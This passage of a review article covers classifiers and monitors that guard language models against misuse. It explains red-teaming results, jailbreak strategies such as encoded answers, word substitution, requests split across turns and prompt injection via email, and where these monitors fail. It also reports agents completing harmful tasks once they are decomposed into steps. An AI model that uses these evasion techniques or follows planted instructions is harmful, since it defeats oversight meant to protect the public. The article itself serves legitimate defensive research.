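CE is cross-entropy. $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which limits overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

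The definition of $p_t$ changed gradually during training. At first it was the classifier's score at token $t$. By three quarters of the way through, it was the highest score at any token so far. The second definition matches deployment, where one high score ends the answer. But under it the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so the team didn't start with it.

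The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not decode an answer written in a private code. Sharma and colleagues foresaw this and trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up coded communication. If such a prompt got past the input classifier, the output classifier still received only the coded text.

### The attacks of 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in some field. A universal jailbreak is more worrying than a trick that works once, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten test questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting such an answer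 at each step, independently of the others, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation but warn that it is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent or equally difficult.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine answered more than six at that standard. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points because they were very long. The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website.

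Anthropic then built a more practical version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's report on the demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Encoding the answer and replacing telltale words with harmless ones were among the most successful strategies, as one would expect when the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt.

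The demonstration was easier to beat than a real product in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally retrain them after a successful attack.

### Two ways past separate classifiers

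In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported further tests of a system with separate input and output classifiers. They sorted the successful attacks into two classes.

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless material, so the request never reaches the input classifier in one piece. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. If the disguise makes sense only beside the request, an output classifier that reads the answer alone has no basis for flagging it. For example, if the request gives flower names to the suspects in a detective novel, the answer "the tulip did it" looks harmless by itself.

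The two attacks work well together, since splitting the request hides it from the input classifier and encoding the answer hides it from the output classifier. Forecasting wouldn't help a monitor that reads only the answer, because the likely continuations would be in the same code.

### The price of a disguise

Disguising the model's answers makes them worse. To measure how much, Cunningham and colleagues ran two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Both attacks split the request into pieces and disguised the answer.

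| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% |
| First attack | 32.3% |
| Second attack | 49% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Measured against that baseline, the first attack removed most of the model's scientific ability, leaving it only seven points above chance. The second attack left about half of the original 49-point margin over chance.

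This is a real obstacle for an attacker who needs many correct steps and can't tell which ones are wrong. But it is weak protection, because the drop in performance depends so much on the attack. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce performance less. They also measured only two attacks, and the disguise didn't depend on the request in either, so the figures don't show how much worse a model performs when it answers in a private code. A more capable model might also handle the extra work better.

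### Reading the answer beside the request

The exchange classifier replaces the two separate classifiers. It first reads the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. Then, as the model writes its answer, it reads each small batch of new tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far.

The classifier now receives the key to a coded answer as well as the text. It also receives the model's output as the model pieces together a scattered request. Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled text tends to resemble the ciphers that their input classifiers had already learned to block.

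The researchers reused the input classifier, which Anthropic had trained to judge prompts, and ran it on the prompt together with the answer as it was generated. This worked, which suggests that much of the 2025 system's weakness came from limits on what each classifier could read. Better training would not have solved the problem for an output classifier that couldn't see the key to an encoded answer.

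Access to the key doesn't guarantee that the classifier can use it. The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller model than the Claude Opus 4 it protected. An attacker could look for a code that Opus can follow and Haiku can't, although a code that difficult would probably also make Opus's answers worse. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

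### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues had outsiders attack both systems, again with eight questions about weapons. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards gives. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The separate classifiers had about 2.1 times as many per query.

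The counts are too small to establish this ratio. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them about 25% of the time. The results are consistent with the exchange classifier being more robust, but they could easily be due to chance.

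The exchange classifier also appeared stronger against the most serious attacks. Four attacks on the separate classifiers obtained answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard, taking an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours, though a single attack is weak evidence of how long another would take.

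The two systems also protected different models, with the separate classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. A newer model might make its classifier look better by refusing more requests itself, or worse by following complicated disguises more accurately and producing more detailed harmful answers. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference matters much, because earlier results showed that classifiers contribute far more protection than the model's own training. In a sample of prompts from the 2025 programme, Sharma and colleagues found that safety training reduced the success rate of attacks from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

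The difference in effort is harder to correct for. Participants sent three times as many queries to the old system, and dividing discoveries by queries corrects for this only if every query is equally likely to lead to a discovery. Someone who sends thousands of slight variations by script adds far more queries than someone who thinks for an hour between attempts, so a system that receives more scripted queries will seem safer than it is.

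### Two answers with the same opening

The exchange classifier is a separate language model, and running it on every conversation is costly. Cunningham and colleagues also built a much cheaper monitor, called a linear probe, that uses the hidden states of the protected model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives a raw score $z_t$, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

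$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, −4 to about 0.018, and +4 to about 0.982. On one open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The training data for the probe had one label per conversation, so a harmless opening shared by a harmful and a harmless answer would ordinarily pull the score towards 0.5. Suppose two answers to the same prompt are each 200 tokens long and share their first 149 tokens. Answer A turns harmful at token 150 and has the label 1, while answer B stays harmless and has the label 0. If the probe scores a shared token at $p$, the loss at that token, added over both answers, is

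$$-\log p - \log(1-p).$$

The first term is smallest when $p$ is 1 and the second when $p$ is 0. Their sum is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 1.39. A score of 0.018, which would correctly treat the opening as harmless, has a loss of 4.04.

The new loss gives each token a weight that depends on the probe's own raw score:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{CE}(y, p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/\tau}}.$$

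The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens of the answer, so the weights add up to 1. This kind of weighting is called a softmax. The "temperature" $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. A token with a raw score of +4 then has about 2,981 times the weight of a token with a score of −4 ($e^{4}/e^{-4} = e^{8} \approx 2{,}981$).

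If the probe gives the opening of answer A a score of −4 and the harmful part +4, the 149 tokens of the opening together have about 0.1% of the weight, so their wrong label of 1 now has almost no effect. The table compares four ways the probe could score the two answers. Each loss is the sum for A and B, with the ordinary loss averaged over the tokens of each answer. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the averaging of neighbouring scores.

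| Shared opening | Rest of A | Rest of B | Ordinary loss | Softmax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +4 | −4 | 3.02 | 0.04 |
| 0 | +4 | −4 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| +4 | +4 | −4 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | 4.04 | 4.04 |

The ordinary loss favours the second row, in which the probe gives intermediate scores until the two answers diverge. The softmax loss favours the first row, in which the probe scores the opening as harmless and raises its score when the harm arrives. The probe can't score everything as harmless, as the last row shows. If all the scores in answer A are low, its tokens have equal weight and each is penalised against the label of 1. The probe therefore has to give a high score somewhere in A, although the labels don't mark where the harm is.

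Softmax weighting penalizes false alarms much more heavily than ordinary averaging does. Suppose the probe scores one token of answer B at +4 and the other 199 at −4. With ordinary averaging, the loss is about 0.04. With softmax weighting, the single token gets 94% of the weight and the loss is about 3.8, roughly a hundred times as much. This suits a streaming monitor, because one false alarm can prevent the user from seeing the rest of the answer.

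A forecaster such as StreamGuard should score an answer's opening at 0.5 if half of its likely continuations turn harmful, and Anthropic's 2025 output classifier had a similar target. With the probe, Anthropic moved from forecasting harm towards detecting harm that is already present. It did so without searching each answer for the point where harm begins, a step the Qwen Team took.

The change doesn't rule out early alarms. The two openings look the same to the probe only if their prompts are identical or produce similar hidden states. If one kind of prompt always leads to harmful answers in the training data, the probe can give a high score from the first token without penalty. The loss discourages early high scores only where some training answers to similar prompts are harmless.

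A probe that detects harm only once it appears will react slightly late, and averaging its scores adds to the delay. If the raw scores jump from −4 to +4 at the onset, their 16-token mean doesn't reach 0 until the eighth harmful token. That delay hardly matters for instructions that run to several pages, but it would matter a great deal if the forbidden content were as short as a murderer's name.

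Cunningham and colleagues tested the softmax weighting and the averaging on about 7,000 conversations from earlier red-teaming. Each improved the probe on its own, and using both worked best. The version that reads all the protected model's layers let through about 1.4% of attacks. Since an alarm at any point counted as a success, the test doesn't show whether the probe catches late harm in time. The researchers also cut the data off at 20,000 tokens, which may have excluded some of the longest documents in which an attacker could scatter a request.

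### A cheap probe and an expensive second opinion

Before the probe was ready, Anthropic reduced costs with a two-stage cascade, in which a small exchange classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The first stage could be oversensitive because it didn't refuse anything itself. In the production system, the probe takes over as the first stage and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those conversations, the system combines the raw scores of the probe and a larger exchange classifier:

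$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives a conversation +3 and the classifier gives it −5, the combined score is −0.6. If the cut-off were 0, the answer would continue. The classifier can therefore overrule a false alarm by the probe, but it can't catch an attack that the probe never passes on.

Averaging the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In the test on earlier attacks, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The combination also did better than a pair of separate classifiers, which takes more compute to run. This is probably because only the probe reads the protected model's hidden states.

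The four systems compare as follows. Running costs are relative to the separate classifiers, which count as 100.

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Running cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
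| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four, but the count is again very small. If the production system were no more robust than the cascade, it would still do this well about half the time.

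The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that read the request and the answer together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a result this favourable to the exchange classifiers would occur only about 4% of the time. Some of the improvement may come from newer classifiers and newer protected models. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the last two systems may be more robust than their vulnerability rates suggest.

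The reduction in extra computing is much more certain than the gain in robustness. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the practical version of the 2025 system. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the 2025 system to 0.05%. The new rate is about a third lower than the rate for the separate classifiers in the table and slightly higher than the rate for the cascade. Anthropic measured it by running the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

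Because harmful requests are rare, most refusals can be false alarms even when a system refuses only one request in 2,000. If one request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon, and a system caught every such request while refusing 0.05% of traffic, only one in 50 of its refusals would be correct. This is a good reason for Anthropic to penalise false alarms so heavily in training. A forecaster that stopped answers at moderate levels of risk would have trouble keeping its refusal rate that low.

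No participant in the official red-teaming programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A programme that pays members of the public can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people find. The conference version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues presents the cascade as the production system, so its abstract gives the cascade's figures. The paper doesn't mention any universal jailbreaks by outside experts for the later system with the probe. That system may be stronger, or experts may have had less time with it.

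### Later attacks and adjustments

In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The following month, *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reported that attackers who can train the protected model on their own data can get past the classifiers without the usual loss of model ability. Probes on the model's hidden states could still recognise the harmful content, with an AUC of at least 0.97, which is encouraging for their use against coded answers. But a probe with that AUC could still miss many harmful answers if the system may refuse only one request in 2,000.

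Anthropic has since used the same design against hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that examines what the probe flags. The company expected the system to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but didn't expect it to be perfectly robust. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks had produced no universal jailbreak, but that AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

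When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This made a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal would have been, much as rewinding did for Qwen3Guard-Stream, so the developer could tolerate more of them. Anthropic set the classifiers to react to many requests that were probably harmless, and they did so in up to 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because Fable 5's classifiers covered far more topics and a session can contain many requests.

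Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get the model to do some security work that the classifiers should have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do the same work, so the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

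Retraining can also make a classifier less strict. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about everyday health. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier, adding more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no red-teaming results.

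## Monitors for harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking steps

Anthropic's exchange classifier can judge a scattered request together with the answer that reassembles it, but an attacker can instead send the pieces one at a time. In this approach, called a decomposition attack, each request gets an ordinary, useful answer. *Conf-Guard* (2026) points out that most classifiers judge a single turn and cannot use the earlier conversation. A cumulative monitor addresses this by rereading the conversation after every new request. Such monitors catch most of the attacks in the main public test, but they also flag far more harmless work than would be acceptable in most products.

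### What a single request reveals

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a decomposition attack as a series of requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that together achieve a harmful goal $h$, although none does so alone:

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "is enough to achieve". In the detective novel example, $h$ stands for learning the murderer's name, and the requests are questions about who was in the house at midnight, who stood to inherit and whose alibi fails.

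Suppose one reader in 1,000 is trying to extract the name this way, and each question is ten times as common among such readers as among the rest. By Bayes' rule, each question multiplies the odds by ten. A monitor that scores each question without using the earlier ones puts the odds at 10 to 999, or about 1%, all three times. A monitor that uses all three questions together multiplies the odds by 1,000, which gives about 50%.

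In this example, the monitor could add up the evidence from each question. Real requests are often recognizably harmful only in combination, so a classifier that scores them separately may find no evidence to add up. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a monitor that accumulated separate scores over four turns flagged only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks.

The calculation also assumes that innocent readers choose each question independently, but someone who asks who was in the house may well go on to ask about alibis out of curiosity. The more often innocent people ask the same series of questions, the weaker the series is as evidence.

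A forecast limited to the current answer works no better than a monitor that resets after each answer, since no single answer is likely to turn harmful. More rollouts or a longer horizon wouldn't change this, because each rollout stops at the end of the answer. To forecast this kind of harm, a monitor would also have to predict what the user will ask next.

### Agents that refuse the task but carry out the steps

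Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and messaging systems. The tasks include tampering with audit records, financial crime and data theft. A language model rewrote each task as three to nine steps, six on average.

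To check that the steps looked harmless, the researchers showed all 1,522 of them, one at a time, to three guard models (classifiers for harmful text). Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the steps harmless, Granite Guardian 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. A person who reviewed 150 steps agreed with each guard on at least 94% of them. Qwen3Guard flagged the most steps, about 53. Even if each belonged to a different task, blocking them would interrupt only about a fifth of the tasks.

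Seven agents then attempted each task, both whole and in steps. A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its steps.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
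| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Six of the agents refused nearly all the undivided tasks but very few of the split ones. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 fewer split tasks in every 100 than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but it refused only about 8 more, so refusals explain only part of the difference. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the stronger models' failures to overthinking. That is a weak safeguard, because a later model may not have the same problem.

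Splitting a task also makes it easier. Qwen3-Coder refused only a quarter of the tasks when given them whole but completed 16%, so it mostly failed for lack of ability. Its completion rate doubled when it received the tasks in steps. This effect probably also explains some of the increase for the other agents.

The agents also had little chance to notice the pattern, because the researchers cleared the conversation history after every step. But keeping the history may not be enough. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that models became much more compliant when a harmful goal was spread over a conversation, even though they kept its history.

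Kothamasu and colleagues left defences to future work, so DecompBench has no results for a monitor that reads the steps together. Such a monitor would first have to link the separate conversations in which the steps arrive.

### Rereading the requests

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a cumulative monitor in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each request, a language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor stops the conversation. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team compared ten models as the monitor. Small models beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if their prompt included worked examples or asked them to reason step by step.

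Chen's team also created a dataset called DecomposedHarm. Its agent portion has 582 harmful tasks and 583 similarly structured harmless tasks. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

Pramod and colleagues used a version of the language model Gemma 4 to write an agent's replies to these requests and simulate its tool results. They tested monitors on the finished conversations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. As a monitor, Gemma caught 96% of the harmful tasks when it read the whole conversation and 78% when it read only the agent's latest message. It caught 94% with Chen's simplest prompt, which includes the requests and tool results but none of the agent's messages, so most of the evidence seems to lie outside those messages.

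A monitor without memory could catch 78% of decomposition attacks because a single step can still be harmful in a smaller way than the final goal. The formal definition requires only that no single request achieves that goal. In 636 of 1,059 labelled conversations, the agent did something concretely harmful, such as entering someone else's account, before it turned to the final goal. The steps in DecompBench look more innocent, so a monitor without memory would probably do much worse on them. A cumulative monitor would probably do worse too, since it also benefits from openly harmful steps.

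Pramod and colleagues repeated the comparison with monitors of different sizes, again with a 10% limit on false positives. The figures below are the shares of harmful tasks that the monitors caught.

| Monitor model | Latest message only | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 69.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 73.0% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 69.7% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 83.6% | 96.9% |
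| Llama 3.1, 70B | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 96.7% |

A monitor with 2 billion parameters that read the whole conversation caught more harmful tasks than monitors with 27 and 70 billion parameters that read only the latest message. Among monitors that read the whole conversation, increasing the size beyond 4 billion parameters made little difference. These results support Chen's case for cheap monitors.

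The two refinements that helped Chen's small models were less reliable here. Asking Gemma to reason before giving a score made it write 49 to 80 times as much text but raised its AUC by at most 0.036. The same change slightly lowered the AUC of Qwen3.6, another monitor model, with every prompt tested. Worked examples were a worse problem for Gemma. They led it to give the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of the harmless tasks, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate within the limit.

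Rereading also takes more compute as the conversation grows. If a user sends $k$ requests of $\ell$ tokens each, a monitor that starts from the beginning each time reads

$$\ell + 2\ell + \dots + k\ell = \frac{\ell\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For seven requests this is four times what a monitor without memory reads, and for 70 requests it is about 35 times. A monitor that saved its internal state between requests, as streaming monitors do between tokens, could avoid most of the repetition.

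### Unrelated requests in between

An attacker can also hide the steps among unrelated requests. Chen's team found that random harmless requests made the harmful goal harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues tested this by giving each gap between consecutive steps a one-half chance of containing a harmless request. The average harmful conversation grew from 30 to 42 messages, but the share of attacks each Gemma monitor caught fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

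Irrelevant text seems to disrupt some other kinds of monitor much more easily. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines a detector that uses gradients, which describe how training on a text would change a model's parameters. Unsafe prompts tend to push the parameters in a characteristic direction. Harmless or unrelated turns pull the combined gradient away from that direction, so a longer conversation can hide the signal. A language model that reads the text itself can ignore irrelevant turns, such as a question about train times.

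The test by Pramod and colleagues used only light padding. A seven-step task has six gaps between steps, and the test added three extra requests on average, while a patient attacker could add fifty with almost no effort. If the conversation becomes ten times as long, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new request processes about a hundred times as much text in total. It could save compute by keeping only recent requests, but then enough padding would push out the early steps.

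### Forecasting a goal or detecting it

In 479 of the 582 harmful tasks in DecomposedHarm, the goal becomes achievable only with the last request. A cumulative monitor that raises an alarm earlier in one of these tasks is probably best described as detecting a plan, although in a sense it also forecasts the harm. It is prompted to identify what the requests so far are for, which it can do only once they reveal a plan. The alarm comes before the final harm because the requests reveal the plan before the user has finished carrying it out.

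*TRACE* (2026) rates conversations on a scale of harmfulness. At one level, the overall direction is clearly harmful, but a natural answer to the current request would not be. At the next level up, a helpful answer would itself have to contain harmful content. A strict decomposition attack may never reach that higher level, so a monitor that flags conversations only once they reach it could miss the whole attack.

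Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, built a monitor called RECAST that forecasts across turns. If $t^*$ is the turn at which harm first appears, RECAST estimates after each turn $t$

$$\pi_t(h) = P(t^* - t = h \mid \text{conversation so far}), \qquad h = 1, 2, 3,$$

along with the probability that no harm appears within three turns. It warns if the three probabilities add up to more than a threshold. RECAST warned of 88.3% of harmful outcomes, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and its false alarm rate was 12.3%. It adds only about 48 milliseconds per turn, or 1.4% of the time the guarded model takes to respond.

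Even this forecaster works only if the steps point to the goal. Well before the harmful turn, its average score was 0.21 for harmful conversations, only 0.15 above the average for matched harmless ones. The gap grew to 0.69 as the harmful turn approached. In one example, the first four turns of a harmful conversation and a harmless one were about preventing vehicle theft, and RECAST scored both at 0.11 or less. Its score for the harmful one jumped to 0.85 at turn 5, when the user began to combine the earlier information about weaknesses. The conversation produced a procedure for theft at turn 6. A good cumulative detector might also have flagged turn 5.

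Forecasting had no advantage over reading the conversation history when Lin and colleagues tested RECAST, a forecasting monitor, against four multi-turn jailbreak methods. RECAST reduced the attacks' average success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%. *THRD* (2026), which checks the history for role-play set-ups, increasingly sensitive topics and earlier turns that build towards harm, reduced it to 45.7%. Adding a version of Qwen3Guard to RECAST lowered the rate to 40.4%.

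RECAST is also much weaker as a defence than its warning rate suggests. If it had warned of 88.3% of the successful attacks and every warning had stopped one, only about 8% of attempts would have succeeded. More than that did, so either many warnings failed to stop an attack, or these attacks were harder to foresee than the conversations behind the 88.3%. A strict decomposition attack could be even harder to foresee, because it lacks the recognisably harmful request that usually ends a multi-turn jailbreak.

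### Legitimate work made of similar steps

On DecomposedHarm, reading the whole history raised the share of harmful tasks that a monitor caught from 78% to 96% under the same limit on false positives, so the gain didn't come from flagging more harmless tasks. False positives are a reasonable concern for such a monitor because a security tester or a fraud investigator may send much the same series of requests as an attacker.

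Seeing a user's earlier requests can also help a monitor avoid false alarms, since an alarming question may look ordinary after the ones that led up to it. *TwinGate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that defences without memory miss harmful intent spread over several requests and flag too many legitimate multi-step queries. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports high recall and very few false positives for a monitor that reads the accumulated prompts for illustrated stories.

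The more serious problem is that a 10% false positive rate is far too high for most products. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught 96% of harmful tasks and flagged 10% of harmless ones, only about one in 100 flagged tasks would be harmful. Pramod and colleagues also tried a 2% limit on false positives. Of the six main combinations of Gemma monitor and attack type, some of which involved another kind of attack, five had no usable threshold at that limit. The monitors gave too many harmless tasks the highest possible score, so a stricter threshold couldn't separate these tasks from the attacks.

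Claude Haiku 4.5 did better in this respect. At its strictest threshold, it caught 55% of the harmful tasks without flagging any of about 130 harmless ones. With so few harmless tasks, however, the true false positive rate could still be about 2%, well above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers refuse.

Long conversations make false alarms more likely. RECAST's false alarm rate was 5.3% for conversations of up to three turns and 19.3% for those of eight or more. The monitor may be less accurate on long histories, but the increase could also come from checking longer conversations more times. A constant risk of 1.8% per turn would produce a false alarm in 5.3% of three-turn conversations and about 20% of twelve-turn ones.

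The harmless tasks in DecomposedHarm are also an incomplete test of the objection, because they resemble the attacks in overall structure but don't necessarily involve the same sensitive actions. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same capabilities that 91 attack tasks needed. Each defence could deny at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or denied too many harmless requests. But the attacker used identities that the company couldn't link, so the defences lacked the history that a cumulative monitor depends on. A fairer test would combine closely matched harmless work with a complete history.

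A company can also make false alarms less harmful by doing something milder than ending the conversation. Passing flagged requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, might work well against decomposition attacks on agents, because the attacker needs a capable model. Kothamasu and colleagues gave a small Llama model, whose refusals had been removed, all 253 of their tasks without dividing them into steps, and it completed none. It might do better on single steps, which they didn't test.

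## The Oxford benchmark on when an alarm should sound

A cumulative monitor can catch most divided tasks and still raise its alarm too early or too late. It might stop a conversation at the user's first ordinary question, or only after the stolen data has gone, and a count of caught attacks would be the same in both cases. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a benchmark that also scores timing. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The team tested 17 monitor configurations on it, of which 14 were prompts for general-purpose language models and three were guard models.

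The divided tasks come from DecomposedHarm. The benchmark adds a second attack, prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool. For example, the agent might open an email containing an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent follows the planted instruction in 1,881 of the injection transcripts and ignores it in the other 947.

### The harm window

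A monitor in this benchmark gives the messages it reads a suspicion score from 1 to 10. It raises the alarm at the first message, $t^*$, whose score reaches a threshold. Pramod and colleagues define the harm window as

$$W = [E,\; O_{\text{exec}}].$$

$E$ is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the tool call that carries out the attacker's final goal. The monitor earns one point for a harmful conversation if its first alarm, at $t^*$, satisfies $E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}$. It earns nothing if that alarm comes earlier or later, or if it never raises one.

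In the paper's running example, a user leads an agent, request by request, into stealing a company's financial data. The conversation has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | A first alarm here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up public information about the company | early |
| 14 | drafts a deceptive email | early |
| 25 | commits to sending the email to employees | earns the point |
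| 51 | enters the company's system as an employee | earns the point |
| 67 | commits to sending the stolen data to the attacker | earns the point |
| 68 | makes the tool call that sends it | earns the point |
| 71 | reports that it has finished | late |

The window runs from message 25 to message 68, which is unusually long. The median is 10 messages for divided tasks and 2 for injections. Message 14 falls outside the window because the labelling rules treat an unsent draft as preparation. A company might reasonably want an alarm at the draft, so the start of the window is partly a policy choice.

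Most earlier measures were more lenient towards early alarms. DecomposedHarm's own scoring gives full credit for an alarm at the very first request, and the on-time measure for single answers also fails to penalize alarms that sound too early. Pramod and colleagues write that they know of no earlier benchmark with a window labelled at both ends, but *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had introduced one a month before.

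### A high AUC and a badly timed alarm

AUC is again the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. The researchers compute it from the highest score in each conversation, so a monitor gets the same AUC whether that score comes at message 1 or message 68.

The table shows how four of the monitors, all using the language model Gemma 4, performed on divided tasks. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

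| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without the history | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The purpose of all the tasks, with the full history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, with the full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotations from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The second monitor had the best AUC and recall of the four but the worst timing. The last monitor makes two calls to the model, one to pick out suspicious quotations and another to score them using only the quotations and the user's first request. This monitor had the best timing of all the configurations, but in half of the harmful conversations its first alarm still fell outside the window or never came.

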